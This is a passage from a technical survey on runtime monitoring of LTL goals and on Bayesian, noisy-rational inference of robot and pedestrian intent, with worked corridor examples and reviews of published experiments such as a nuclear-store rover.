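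Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives the same three verdicts as the definition. A trajectory is a good prefix exactly when the rewritten formula is true of every run, and a bad prefix exactly when it is true of none. Bauer and Falcone had stated this equivalence without proving it.

The proof does not give a program a way to recognise that a formula is true of every run. When the robot reaches the lab, the rules turn ◇a into "true ∨ ◇a", and the program has to simplify this to "true" before it can report anything. Simplifying also keeps the formula short, since repeated rewriting can otherwise make it exponentially long.

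Basic simplifications are not enough for correct verdicts, however. Amjad and colleagues give the example (○a) ∨ (○¬a), "the robot is in the lab at the next step, or it is not". The verdict should be "true" before the robot moves, but a simplifier that handles only facts about the present step will not return it until one more step has passed. With □(¬h ∨ ◇false), the delay can be endless. Once the robot enters the hazard room, the formula contains ◇false, which the rules rewrite to itself at every later step. A simplifier that does not reduce ◇false to false will never report the violation.

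To match the definition exactly, the simplifier must recognise every formula that all runs satisfy and every formula that no run satisfies. Amjad and colleagues suggest building Büchi automata for the rewritten formula and its negation, then checking whether each accepts anything. This amounts to carrying out the first two steps of Bauer and colleagues' construction while the robot is moving, which is slow. A practical tool may reasonably use a quick simplifier that gives some verdicts late, but then an "inconclusive" verdict does not prove that both outcomes are still possible.

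### Continuations that a known controller allows

Bauer and colleagues' monitor treats every sequence of labels as possible. A map that rules out some continuations can allow the monitor to reach more verdicts, as it did in the corridor with one-way doors. An observer who also knows something about the robot's controller can rule out still more continuations.

In *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, Leucker defines the *predictive* verdict on a trajectory in the same way as the ordinary one, except that it considers only the continuations that a given model of the system allows.

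Leucker requires the model to include every run that the real system can produce, though it may include others. Extra runs can only make "inconclusive" verdicts more common. If a run is missing, the robot could go on to make that run, and the verdict could then be wrong.

If the model allows every sequence of labels, the predictive verdict is the same as the ordinary one. If it allows exactly the system's own runs, the verdict before the first step shows whether all of those runs satisfy the formula. Determining this is called model checking, and it can take a lot of computation for a large system. A rough model, such as a map, lies between these extremes. The only change to the monitor's construction is to combine each Büchi automaton with the model before checking its states for accepting continuations. The monitor's size can be exponential in the size of the model and, as before, doubly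 exponential in the length of the formula.

In the corridor, knowing the robot's controller can let an observer determine whether □◇a holds. Suppose the robot always walks from cell 5 to the dock, where it loads one of two programs. The "patrol" program sends it back and forth between the dock and the lab forever, and the "park" program makes it wait at the dock forever. The observer knows both programs but not which one the robot will load.

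When the robot reaches the dock at step 5, □◇a is still inconclusive because both programs are possible. If the robot is in cell 1 at step 6, only the patrol program remains, so □◇a is true. If it is still at the dock, only the park program remains, so □◇a is false. No finite number of visits to the lab could confirm this goal without the model, but with the model, the step to cell 1 confirms it before the robot has visited the lab.

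If we add a third program, under which the robot patrols for any number of rounds and then parks, leaving the dock still confirms ◇a because the robot will reach the lab at least once. But □◇a is now inconclusive for as long as the robot patrols, because any round could be its last.

The difference comes from the loops each model allows. In a finite model where every path counts as a possible run, □◇a is true if every loop the robot can still reach passes through the lab, and false if none of them does. If some loops include the lab and others avoid it, the verdict is inconclusive.

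Such a model can therefore confirm "infinitely often" only if it also implies a deadline. If the model has n states and the robot goes n steps without visiting the lab, the robot must have been in some state twice, and so has completed a loop that avoids the lab. If the model has no such loop, the robot must visit the lab at least once in every n steps. In effect, a stronger safety goal has replaced the recurrence goal.

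Usually only a robot's operator or manufacturer has a model this detailed. Someone watching an unknown drone will not have its control program, and anyone who had it would have little need to infer the drone's intent. Predictive verdicts are therefore more useful for checking whether a known robot can still complete its mission than for working out what an unknown robot is trying to do.

### A rover in a nuclear store

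In *Predictive Varanus*, Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) built a predictive monitor and tested it on a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover drives between waypoints and measures the radiation at each. It can continue after a green reading, but must abort the mission and return to the entrance after an orange or red one.

Their model of the rover is written in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for describing which events a system can perform and in what order. The monitor first checks that the model allows each new event, then computes the predictive verdict over the continuations the model still allows.

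If the model does not allow an event, the monitor outputs "rejected" instead of one of the usual three verdicts. Without this output, Leucker's definition would make the verdict both true and false. No continuations remain after a trajectory that the model rules out, so it is vacuously true that every continuation satisfies the formula and that every continuation violates it.

Ferrando and colleagues monitored three goals:

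- *completion*: the rover eventually completes its mission;
- *abortion*: whenever a reading is orange or red, the rover eventually aborts;
- *coverage*: the rover eventually goes to each of five waypoints.

For each verdict, they compared the event at which the monitor reported it with the later completion or abortion of the mission, which made the outcome explicit.

| Mission | Goal | Verdict | Reported at event | Explicit at event |
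|---|---|---|---|---|
| all readings green | completion | true | 25 | 25 |
| all readings green | coverage | true | 17 | 25 |
| red reading | completion | false | 9 | 11 |
| red reading | abortion | true | 10 | 11 |
| orange reading | completion | false | 13 | 15 |

Little of the largest gain, eight events, comes from prediction. Coverage is a guarantee formula, so a monitor with no model would also confirm it once the rover reached the last waypoint. The eight events are the rest of the mission, which could not have affected the verdict.

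The gains of one and two events are smaller but more impressive. Completion is also a guarantee formula, so a monitor without a model could never refute it, since even a rover that had aborted might start again. The abortion goal has the same form as the delivery goal in the corridor, so without a model no finite trajectory could confirm or refute it. With the rover's model, a monitor can reach both verdicts because every path that follows a high reading leads to an abort, which ends the mission. Ferrando and colleagues explain both verdicts by saying that an abort has become inevitable. This is puzzling because an inevitable abort should settle both goals at the same event, but their results put the verdicts one event apart.

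Over 27 runs, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, most of it spent on prediction. Larger models were much more expensive. Ferrando and colleagues generated artificial models with many connections between states and measured both the preparation time and the time per event:

| States in the model | Preparation | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
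| 50 | 1.8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 100 | 25 seconds | 65 milliseconds |
| 200 | about 390 seconds | 700 to 760 milliseconds |

Doubling the number of states from 100 to 200 multiplied the preparation time by about 15. Preparation happens only once, before the mission, so the time the monitor takes to process each event may matter more. At 200 states, the monitor would fall behind a robot that performed two events per second. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to their current implementation and suggest that a faster one could replace it.

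### What happens when the model is wrong

All these verdicts assume that the rover behaves as its model describes. Suppose it measures red radiation, and the monitor reports that completion is now impossible. If a software fault then makes the rover continue despite the reading, it may still complete the mission. The monitor will output "rejected" at the first event that the model does not allow, but an operator may already have acted on the earlier, wrong verdict.

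The rejection at least comes promptly. In both Leucker's definition and the rover's model, every path through the model counts as a possible run, so any departure from the model shows up at a particular event. If a model simply assumed that "the robot returns to the lab infinitely often", □◇a would be true from the start, and no finite trajectory could reveal that the assumption was false.

### When the robot moves at random

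A model of the robot may include probabilities, as in a *Markov chain*, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Suppose the robot in the corridor chooses at random among its available moves at every step. Pacing between cells 4 and 5 forever is still possible, so the verdict on □◇a is still inconclusive. But the probability of pacing forever is zero, since the robot would have to keep making the same choices forever.

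The general result concerns *closed classes*, which are sets of states that the chain can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. In a finite chain, two things happen with probability 1.

The chain eventually enters a closed class. If the chain has n states, every state has a path of at most n moves to a closed class. Let p be the smallest probability, over all starting states, of entering a closed class within n moves. Since p > 0, the probability of still being outside every closed class after kn moves is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

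Once inside the class, the chain visits every state in it infinitely often with probability one. From anywhere in the class, the probability of reaching a given state within n moves is again at least some fixed positive number. By the same argument, however many times the chain has visited that state, the probability that it never visits it again is zero.

After the robot enters a closed class, □◇a therefore has probability 1 if the class contains the lab and 0 otherwise. Before then, its probability is the chance that the robot will end up in a closed class containing the lab.

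The original corridor is a single closed class, so □◇a and "visit the hazard room infinitely often" both have probability 1 before the robot moves. The robot isn't trying to do either. A high probability that a run will satisfy a formula is not by itself evidence that the formula is the robot's intent.

Suppose again that two doors are one-way, so the robot can enter the lab but not leave it, and can pass from cell 5 to cell 4 but not back. There are now two closed classes, the lab on its own and cells 0 to 4. Let pᵢ be the probability of ending up in the lab from cell i. Then p₄ = 0 and, for the lab itself, p₁₀ = 1. From cells 5 to 8 the robot is equally likely to go left or right, so each pᵢ is the average of its two neighbours, and the values rise in equal steps from p₄ to p₉.

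From cell 9 the robot goes to cell 8, the lab or the hazard room with equal probability, and it always eventually returns from the hazard room to cell 9. If pₙ is the probability of □◇a from cell n, then p₉ = (p₈ + 1 + p₉)/3, and the probability rises by 1/6 with each cell from cell 4 to cell 9. The probability is 1/6 at the start in cell 5 and 5/6 if the robot reaches cell 9. It becomes 1 if the robot enters the lab and 0 if it returns to cell 4. The three-valued verdict is "inconclusive" in both cell 5 and cell 9.

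Fischer uses the same argument for every LTL formula by pairing the states of the chain with the states of an automaton for the formula. The automaton must be deterministic so that the robot's moves alone determine the automaton's path. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for ◇□a, so Fischer uses a Rabin automaton, which can also require some states to occur only finitely often. Once a run enters a closed class of pairs, the probability that it satisfies the formula is either 0 or 1, depending on the class.

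### When the probabilities are unknown

Fischer's main contribution is a monitor for a chain whose states are visible but whose size and probabilities are unknown. The monitor records every state and move so far. Once the robot returns to a recorded state, the monitor treats the recorded moves as the only ones the robot will make from then on. Under that assumption, the recorded states contain exactly one closed class, and the monitor outputs "true" if that class satisfies the formula and "false" otherwise.

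This assumption may be wrong, because the robot may have an exit that it has not yet taken. To measure how serious the doubt is, Fischer assumes that every possible move has at least some minimum probability, p_min. If the robot has left every state in the class at least m times without using an exit, the monitor's confidence in its verdict is

(1 / (1 − p_min))^m.

This number is a likelihood ratio. A confidence of 100 means that the trajectory is at least 100 times as probable under the best-fitting chain as under any chain for which the verdict might be wrong.

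For example, suppose the robot has completed 50 rounds between the dock and the lab. If every possible move has a probability of at least 10%, the confidence in □◇a is about 194. If the minimum is 1%, the same 50 rounds give a confidence of only about 1.7. With no minimum, the confidence would stay at 1 forever, because an exit could always be rare enough to explain why the robot had not taken it. Like the deadline in the controller example, the minimum probability limits how long an alternative can go undetected.

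Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without limit. But the monitor can't tell when this has happened, and the result applies only if it sees the complete state of the chain. A patrolling robot's next move from cell 5 depends on which way it is heading, so the state has to include its direction. If its program also contains a hidden counter that stops the patrol after 50 rounds, the confidence will be highest just before the robot stops.

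A likelihood ratio also differs from the probability that the formula is true. To calculate that probability, the observer would need to know how likely each chain was before seeing the trajectory. Fischer avoids this step on the grounds that engineers design systems rather than drawing them from a known distribution.

### When the observer cannot see every label

So far the observer has always known which room the robot was in. Now suppose that sensors report only when the robot is at the dock or in the lab. The observer can count steps but cannot tell whether the robot is in the corridor or the hazard room.

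With a full view, a monitor confirms ◇h as soon as the robot steps into the hazard room. Suppose instead that the monitor has only these sensors, and a robot goes from cell 5 to cell 9, steps into the hazard room and straight out again, and arrives in the lab at step 7. A second robot that first steps back to cell 4 and then walks to the lab also arrives at step 7. The sensors report the same thing in both cases, so the verdict on ◇h is inconclusive even though the first robot has been in the hazard room.

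An observer can sometimes infer a slightly longer visit to the hazard room without seeing the robot there. Each move takes the robot from an odd-numbered cell to an even-numbered one or back, if we count the hazard room as even. Without waiting, it can therefore reach the lab only after an odd number of steps. If it first reaches the lab at step 8 and has not been at the dock, it must have waited in the hazard room, the only other place where it can wait. The observer can then confirm ◇h.

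Bollig defines verdicts for this situation by what the observer knows. The verdict is "true" if the formula holds on every run of the model that matches the observations, and "false" if it fails on every such run. The observer is now uncertain about the robot's past as well as its future.

Much of the research on such problems concerns *diagnosis*, in which the observer tries to detect an error it cannot see directly. Bollig illustrates diagnosis with four systems, each of which normally shows the signal p at every step but may also have such an error.

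| System | What the observer sees if an error occurs | Can the observer detect the error? |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | p at the error and for one more step, then r forever | yes, two steps later |
| S₂ | p forever | no |
| S₃ | p, except for no signal at the step of the error | yes, at once |
| S₄ | p for any finite number of further steps, then r forever | yes, but with no limit on the delay |

In S₂, the hidden label prevents the observer from ever reaching a verdict. This property is called opacity, and it is useful to a designer who wants to keep an event secret. In S₄, the observer always finds out eventually, but can never take a long run of p as a sign that all is well.

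S₄ depends on a model that allows p to continue for any finite time after an error, but not forever. According to Bollig, this cannot happen in a finite model where every path counts as a possible run. In such a model, if the observer always detects the error eventually, it always does so within some fixed number of steps. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether detection is guaranteed within a given delay of D steps, by searching for two runs that look the same to the observer, where one had an error D steps ago and the other has had none.

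A good model can also more than make up for a hidden label. In another of Bollig's examples, the system idles for a while and then either has an error and shows r from then on, or succeeds and shows s from then on without ever having an error. The observer cannot see the error, but can conclude from r that it has occurred and from s that it never will. An observer who could see errors but had no model could never conclude that an error will never occur.

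If the model includes probabilities, observations that prove nothing may still be informative. Suppose a healthy robot has a one in ten chance of beeping at each step, and a faulty one has a one in five chance. Either could produce any finite pattern of beeps, but after a few thousand steps an observer can almost certainly tell from the frequency which robot it is. Researchers describe such systems as hidden Markov chains, in which the observer sees outputs instead of states. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) shows that monitoring such a chain is equivalent to deciding which of two chains produced a series of outputs.

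Monitors for these systems can make mistakes. CPS-VO's *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes one pair of measures for how often they do, acceptance accuracy for false alarms and rejection accuracy for missed ones. Hidden states also make it harder to reduce the number of observations a monitor uses. In *Selective Monitoring*, Grigore and Kiefer study monitors that skip some observations to use as few as possible on average. Simple optimal monitors exist and are easy to compute when each output reveals the state, but Grigore and Kiefer prove an undecidability result for hidden states.

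The probabilities usually come from data, so they are uncertain too. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a model of an autonomous system in which each probability is an interval instead of a single number. Their monitor uses these intervals to estimate the risk of a safety violation.

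## How does belief about intent grow before a goal is reached?

Someone watching an unfamiliar robot rarely has a model of its controller, but can still assume that the robot has a goal and tends to take an efficient route to it. Every move, including the first, is then evidence about the goal. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan built their 2021 monitor on this assumption. It starts from a list of possible intents, calculates how probable each observed move would be under each one, and shifts belief towards the intents that made the moves probable.

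### Patterns with gaps

The list of intents comes from patterns, which are formulas with gaps where labels go. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan give four common ones:

| Pattern | Meaning | Number of formulas in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| □¬? | avoid a region | 3 |
| ◇? | reach a region | 3 |
| ◇(? ∧ ◇?) | reach one region, then another | 6 |
| ◇? ∧ □¬? | reach one region and avoid another | 6 |

An observer can require the two gaps in a pattern to be filled with different labels, which excludes contradictions such as ◇a ∧ □¬a. With this requirement, the corridor's three labels give 18 formulas, and K labels give 2K². Before the robot moves, the monitor assigns every formula the same probability.

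The probabilities of the listed formulas always add up to 1, even if the robot's real goal isn't among them. A high probability for one formula therefore means only that it explains the moves better than the others do.

### Noisy rationality

To learn from a move, the monitor needs the probability that a robot with intent φ would go from its current cell x to a neighbouring cell c. A perfectly efficient robot would always choose the cheapest way forward, but a single inefficient step would then refute every goal it did not serve. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan instead assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which cheaper options are exponentially more probable:

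P(c | x, φ) = exp(−β(ω(x, c) + C(c, φ))) / Σ exp(−β(ω(x, c′) + C(c′, φ)))

Here ω(x, c) is the cost of the move, C(c, φ) is the cost of completing the goal from c, and the sum runs over every cell c′ the robot could have moved to. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) traces the model to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book on individual choice.

The parameter β sets how reliably the robot chooses the shorter path. At β = 0, it chooses randomly among the available moves, regardless of its goal. As β grows, it comes closer to always taking the shortest path. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan describe β only as a chosen positive number and do not report the value they used.

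Suppose the robot is in cell 5 of the corridor, its goal is ◇a, and β = 1. If it steps right, reaching the lab will take five moves in total, counting this one. If it steps left, it will take seven, because the robot has to undo the step. The probability of stepping right is

e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.881,

which leaves 0.119 for stepping left. Only the difference of two moves matters, so the probabilities are the same in cells 6, 7 and 8. Under the goal ◇b they swap, and the robot steps right with probability 0.119.

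### Three steps to the right

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into belief. If π(φ) is the probability of φ before the robot moves from x to x′, then its probability afterwards satisfies

P(φ | x, x′) ∝ P(x′ | x, φ) × π(φ),

and the monitor rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the two hypotheses, ◇a and ◇b, are equally probable at the start. A step to the right is 0.881/0.119 = e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under ◇a as under ◇b. After one such step, the odds are 7.4 to 1 in favour of the lab. After two they are about 55 to 1, and after three about 403 to 1, a probability of 99.75%. The robot is then in cell 8, still two moves from the lab.

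RV-LTL's verdict on ◇a is still "presumably false" at that moment. This does not contradict a 99.75% belief about the robot's goal, because the verdict is about the run.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on β. After n steps to the right the odds are e^(2βn), so one step at β = 3 gives the same odds as three steps at β = 1. At β = 0.1, three steps give odds of only 1.8 to 1. The starting probabilities matter too. If the observer knew that trips to the dock were 400 times as common as trips to the lab, three steps to the right at β = 1 would make the two goals about equally probable.

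### Intents that predict the same moves

The patrol □◇a can be added to the list with the same kind of cost, which counts only the path to the first accepting state. The automata for □◇a and ◇a both first enter their accepting states when the robot first reaches the lab. Every cell therefore has the same cost under both formulas, and every move has the same probability, so the ratio of the probabilities under the two formulas stays at 1.

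If ◇a, □◇a and ◇b each start with a probability of one third, three steps to the right leave ◇b with 0.1% and the other two with 49.9% each. The observer has learned that the robot is heading for a, but not whether it will keep returning there. If the observer had initially thought ◇a nine times as likely as □◇a, that ratio would not have changed. The 2021 monitor excludes □◇a from its hypotheses, but adding it would not have been enough to distinguish it from ◇a. A later two-level monitor by the same researchers takes account of what happens after the first visit to a.

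The hazard room and the lab are another such pair. Both open off cell 9, so they are equally far from every cell up to that point, and the ratio between ◇a and ◇h stays at 1 until the robot leaves cell 9. Entering the lab then favours ◇a by 7.4 to 1. With the robot in cell 8, an observer who had left ◇h off the list would have been 99.75% sure that it was heading for the lab, even though the hazard room was just as likely.

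Prohibitions can be harder still to detect. Every move has the same probability under ◇a as under ◇a ∧ □¬h until the robot reaches cell 9. There, the robot enters the lab with probability 0.881 if it must avoid the hazard room and 0.787 if it need not. Passing the hazard room's door therefore favours the prohibition by only 1.12 to 1. The evidence would be much stronger if the hazard room lay across the shortest route and the robot made a long detour around it.

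### Making room for a new goal

Bayes' rule on its own assumes that the robot has had the same goal all along. In a much longer corridor, a robot that walked fifty steps towards the lab and then turned back for the dock would have to take fifty steps towards the dock before the odds were even again. The monitor would keep forecasting a return to the lab for most of that walk.

This is why Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's monitor spreads 30% of the belief evenly over the hypothesis set H after each update. With ε = 0.3, the formula for this mixing step is

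new π(φ) = (1 − ε) × P(φ | x, x′) + ε/|H|

With two hypotheses, the probability of each becomes 0.7 times its previous value plus 0.15. The table shows the belief in ◇a as the robot walks from cell 5 to the lab.

| Step | Cell | Without mixing | With mixing, just after the update | With mixing, before the next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.822 |
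| 3 | 8 | 0.9975 | 0.972 | 0.830 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.9997 | 0.973 | 0.831 |
| 5 | lab | 0.99995 | 0.973 | 0.831 |

With mixing, three steps give odds of 34 to 1 instead of 403 to 1, and further steps hardly help. However long the corridor, the monitor's belief would never rise above about 0.973, where the gain from one more step to the right only offsets the loss from mixing.

In return, the monitor reacts quickly if the robot turns round. Once the belief in ◇a has levelled off, one step to the left cuts it from 97% to 40%, and a second cuts it to 9%. But a robot that is still heading for the lab also steps the wrong way 12% of the time at β = 1, and the monitor reacts just as strongly to these slips.

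Mixing also prevents a violation from permanently ruling out an intent in this monitor. Bayes' rule alone would reduce the belief in that intent to zero and keep it there, but with two hypotheses the mixing step immediately raises it to 15%.

### After the first visit

The monitor computes every cost from the automaton's initial state, as if the robot had visited nothing so far. Together with mixing, this can reverse the monitor's result even when the mission is going perfectly.

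Suppose the robot's mission is ◇a ∧ ◇b, which means it must visit both the lab and the dock. The only other hypothesis is ◇b ∧ □¬a, which means it must visit the dock and never enter the lab. The robot goes to the lab first and then heads straight for the dock.

| Step | Move | Probability under ◇a ∧ ◇b | Probability under ◇b ∧ □¬a | Belief in ◇a ∧ ◇b after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 to 9 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.973 |
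| 5 | 9 to the lab | 0.787 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | lab to 9 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 7 | 9 to 8 | 0.107 | 0.881 | 0.140 |
| 8 | 8 to 7 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.043 |

At step 5, the robot visits the lab, which proves that the run violates ◇b ∧ □¬a. Three steps later, the monitor gives that formula a probability of 96%. The monitor treats the run as restarted, so a robot that has to visit both rooms should return to the nearby lab before making the long trip to the dock. Walking away from the lab looks inefficient, even though the robot has already been there.

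This result makes more sense if the formula describes only the robot's next task. "Go to the dock from here, without going through the lab" describes well what the robot is doing at step 8 and correctly predicts its next few steps. Collision avoidance needs little more than that, but on this reading the monitor's probabilities do not indicate which formula the robot is pursuing over its whole run.

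### Forecasting positions

The monitor forecasts by simulation. It draws an intent at random according to its current belief, then draws a move according to that intent. It repeats this for as many steps as the forecast needs, applying the mixing step again and drawing a fresh intent at each one. Running the simulation 300 times gives a distribution over future positions.

This design weakens the link between the inferred intent and the forecast. Suppose there are again two hypotheses, ◇a and ◇b, and the belief in ◇a has levelled off. The monitor draws ◇a with probability 0.73 for the first simulated step. This probability falls to 0.56 by the fifth step and 0.51 by the tenth, so the simulated robot soon wanders at random.

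If the corridor were long enough for the robot to keep walking right for ten more steps, the monitor would give its true position a probability of only 0.3%. The forecast would be much better if the simulated robot kept one intent throughout. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan acknowledge that the method ignores correlations between intents over time and expect that including them would improve accuracy. The difference may be smaller on a map with many regions, because several intents can require the same next moves.

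Their illustrated example shows belief rising and falling over a longer mission. The map has four regions, and the robot's intent is to visit two of them and avoid a third. The monitor uses the robot's last five positions. After two observations, it already has a guess for the region the robot is avoiding. At step 7, it cannot determine which of the other three the robot is heading for, but it correctly predicts a right turn while the robot is still driving straight. By step 12, the first destination is clear. At step 19, after the robot has moved on, two regions are again plausible, and the monitor rates the true destination as more likely.

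### The 2021 experiments

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the monitor on two sets of trajectories. For the first, they placed 3 or 5 regions at random on square grids with sides of 20, 50 or 100 cells, then randomly chose some regions as targets and made the rest obstacles. They generated routes with a probabilistic roadmap planner, which scatters random points over a map and searches for a path along links between them. These routes were usually close to the shortest.

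The second set comes from *THÖR* (2019), a public dataset of people, instead of robots, walking around an 8.4 by 18.8 metre room. It includes their accurate positions, a map of obstacles and the coordinates of the goals. The room has five goal locations and an obstacle in the middle. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan divided the room into a grid of 50 by 50 cells and picked 277 trajectory segments at random.

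The monitor forecast positions 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew and as the number of regions rose from 3 to 5, which raised the number of hypotheses from 8 to 32. At 10 steps, the forecasts were useful nearly 70% of the time. Results were similar for people and for the planner's routes, which the authors take as partial support for noisy rationality.

A forecast counted as correct if it gave the true position a probability of at least 0.01. This standard is lenient, because a forecast can pass with 99% of its probability on other cells, and up to a hundred cells can meet the threshold at once. With 300 simulations, only three need to end in the right cell.

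The standard also measures how well an observer predicts the robot's movements, not whether the observer identifies its intent. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan do not report how often the true formula ranked first. In cell 6, an observer who wrongly believes the robot's goal is the hazard room will predict its next three positions as well as one who correctly believes the goal is the lab. An observer who is right about the lab can still mispredict the robot's position if it moves more slowly than expected.

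People in the THÖR room also had to avoid a robot that was not on the monitor's map. *Interaction-Merged Motion Planning* (2025) reports that the robot patrolled a fixed path regardless of who was nearby, and that people adjusted their movements to it. A monitor that models only the fixed obstacle would treat a step aside for the robot as random error or as evidence for a different goal.

The computation times, measured on a laptop, were as follows. The published table gives no unit, but the numbers are presumably seconds.

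| Task | 20 × 20 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the product of map and automaton | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Inferring intent among 32 hypotheses | 0.16 | 0.56 | 2.13 |

The 300 simulations added 0.28 to the computing time for forecasts of 5 steps, 0.55 for 10 steps and 0.81 for 15 steps. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan conclude that the monitor can work in real time, but that depends on how quickly the robot changes cells. Cells in the THÖR grid are 0.17 to 0.38 metres across, so a person walking at one metre per second crosses one in less than half a second. If the unit of computing time is seconds, inferring the intent and forecasting ten steps would take about 1.1 seconds.

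### How often does the true goal come out on top?

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tested goal identification on simulated pedestrians who walked to one of 24 places on nearly shortest paths. One of their methods combines noisy rationality with a starting belief based on where the same pedestrian went on earlier trips. The table shows how often the goal it assigned the highest probability was the true one.

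| Share of the path observed | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34.8% |
| 90% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 93.1% |

Seeing half a path helps considerably, since the earlier trips alone would have given 12.3%, but the method still picks the wrong goal about two times in three. In the corridor, belief grew much faster because the two goals lay in opposite directions. On a map with 24 places, many places, such as the lab and the hazard room, share most of a route.

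These conditions also favoured the method because its model of movement closely matched the simulator. Doering and colleagues treat the method's performance as an approximate upper bound on what an observer could achieve. Their own neural network did slightly better halfway along the path, at 36.3%, but reached only 55.6% given the whole path.

Some of the simulated pedestrians wrongly believed certain places were closed, so they went somewhere else. An observer who correctly identifies a pedestrian's destination may still misjudge where the pedestrian would have preferred to go.

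### When neither the goal nor β is known

Yin and colleagues (2025) estimate the robot's goal and its rationality parameter together. Their parameter, α, plays the same role as β. Their formula for a move looks different because it uses the extra distance the move adds to the shortest route. Subtracting the same shortest distance from every option doesn't change the probabilities, so the two models agree for a single destination.

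The method has two additions:

- *The goal can switch.* A matrix H gives the probability of switching from each goal to each other goal between steps. Before every observation, the monitor updates the probability of goal i to the sum, over all goals j, of the probability of j times the probability of switching from j to i.
- *The parameter α is uncertain.* For each goal, the monitor keeps a probability distribution over possible values of α. It averages the probability of each observed move over that distribution, then uses the move to update the distribution as well.

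The 2021 mixing step is a special case of the first addition, in which the robot keeps its goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one uniformly from the whole list. A general matrix can also represent knowledge such as "robots that were going to the lab usually go to the dock next". Yin and colleagues had no such knowledge in their experiments and made all the other goals equally likely after a switch. As printed, their formula for the chance of keeping a goal is 1 − 1/(0.0025N), which is negative for their 45 goals. They may have meant 1 − 0.0025N, which gives an 11% chance of switching at each step.

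They compared four versions of the method on 500 simulated trajectories. The robot moved on a grid of 81 by 61 cells, switched to a new goal every 30 to 100 steps, and had a different α for each stretch.

| Version | Average probability given to the true goal | Accuracy of position forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| fixed goal, fixed α | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| fixed goal, estimated α | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| switching goal, fixed α | 0.31 | 0.55 |
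| switching goal, estimated α | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Allowing for a change of goal accounts for most of the improvement. Estimating α helps a little, but only if the monitor also allows for a change of goal. Otherwise, it can mistake a robot that has changed its goal for one that moves erratically. Accuracy is how often the most probable area contained the true position, averaged over the next 20 steps, which is a much stricter test than the 2021 one. Even the best version assigned the true goal an average probability of only about a third, though a uniform guess among the 45 candidates would assign it 2%.

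In eight trials with a real quadrotor drone and a four-legged robot, people changed the goal by hand while the robot was moving. The method took 1.83 milliseconds per step on average, or about 547 updates per second. Yin and colleagues also tested it on public recordings of pedestrians, where its forecasts for the next 4.8 seconds were off by 0.34 to 0.46 metres on average, depending on the scene. Three neural networks that each made 20 forecasts were off by 0.54 to 1.47 metres when all 20 counted. When only the closest forecast counted, the best network was off by 0.13 to 0.35 metres, but someone who has to avoid a collision cannot know in advance which forecast will be closest.

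Every intent in this method is a single destination, so it does not represent goals such as "visit both rooms" or "never enter the hazard room". The method handles uncertainty about movement better than the 2021 monitor but can express fewer goals.

### Mistakes that repeat

The noisy rationality model treats each inefficient step as a separate accident. Laidlaw and Dragan object that people's deviations tend to be consistent. In their example, someone takes a longer route to work four days in a row, and the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. It assumes that once the goal and current position are known, past choices don't affect the next one.

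Assuming this independence can make an observer far too confident. Suppose 5% of robots bound for the dock always start by driving three cells away from it, perhaps to calibrate their navigation, and all other robots follow the noisy-rationality model with β = 1. Three steps to the right from cell 5 then favour the lab by only 13 to 1. The noisy-rationality model alone gives 403 to 1, because it treats the steps as three independent errors by a dock-bound robot and ignores the habit that could produce all three.

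Laidlaw and Dragan tested noisy rationality on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*. Even when given the players' objective, the model predicted their next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies (rules for acting in every situation), so a player's early habits inform later predictions. It did almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other players. They conclude that if noisy rationality fails to explain behaviour when the goal is known, using it to infer the goal from behaviour will also fail. This is a serious concern for monitoring people, but noisy rationality fits robots that run a shortest-path planner better.

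*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to a person's behaviour improves inference, but that no value of β can always reproduce a systematic bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted agent that heads for a small nearby reward because it cannot see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will wrongly conclude that the agent does not much prefer the larger reward. To choose with exactly the probabilities this model assigns, an agent would also need perfect estimates of what every option is worth, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes.

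An observer who estimates β can at least detect when none of the hypotheses fits. Suppose the robot paces between cells 5 and 6. Each step to the right favours ◇a and each step back favours ◇b by the same amount, so without mixing the belief returns to 50% after every round trip. The observer can't tell from that figure that both hypotheses are poor. But after ten round trips, the robot's moves are nearly 6,000 times as probable under β = 0, where it moves at random, as under either goal with β = 1.

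*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) uses β this way, to measure how much a robot should trust its predictions of a person's movement. When the person behaves unexpectedly, the estimate of β falls and the predictions spread out, so the robot keeps a greater distance. Updating β made little difference when the robot's model explained the person's movement well. When the person had a goal or was avoiding an obstacle that the model did not include, the robot's routes were safer and more efficient than with a fixed β.

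## Can an intent to do something forever be inferred at all?

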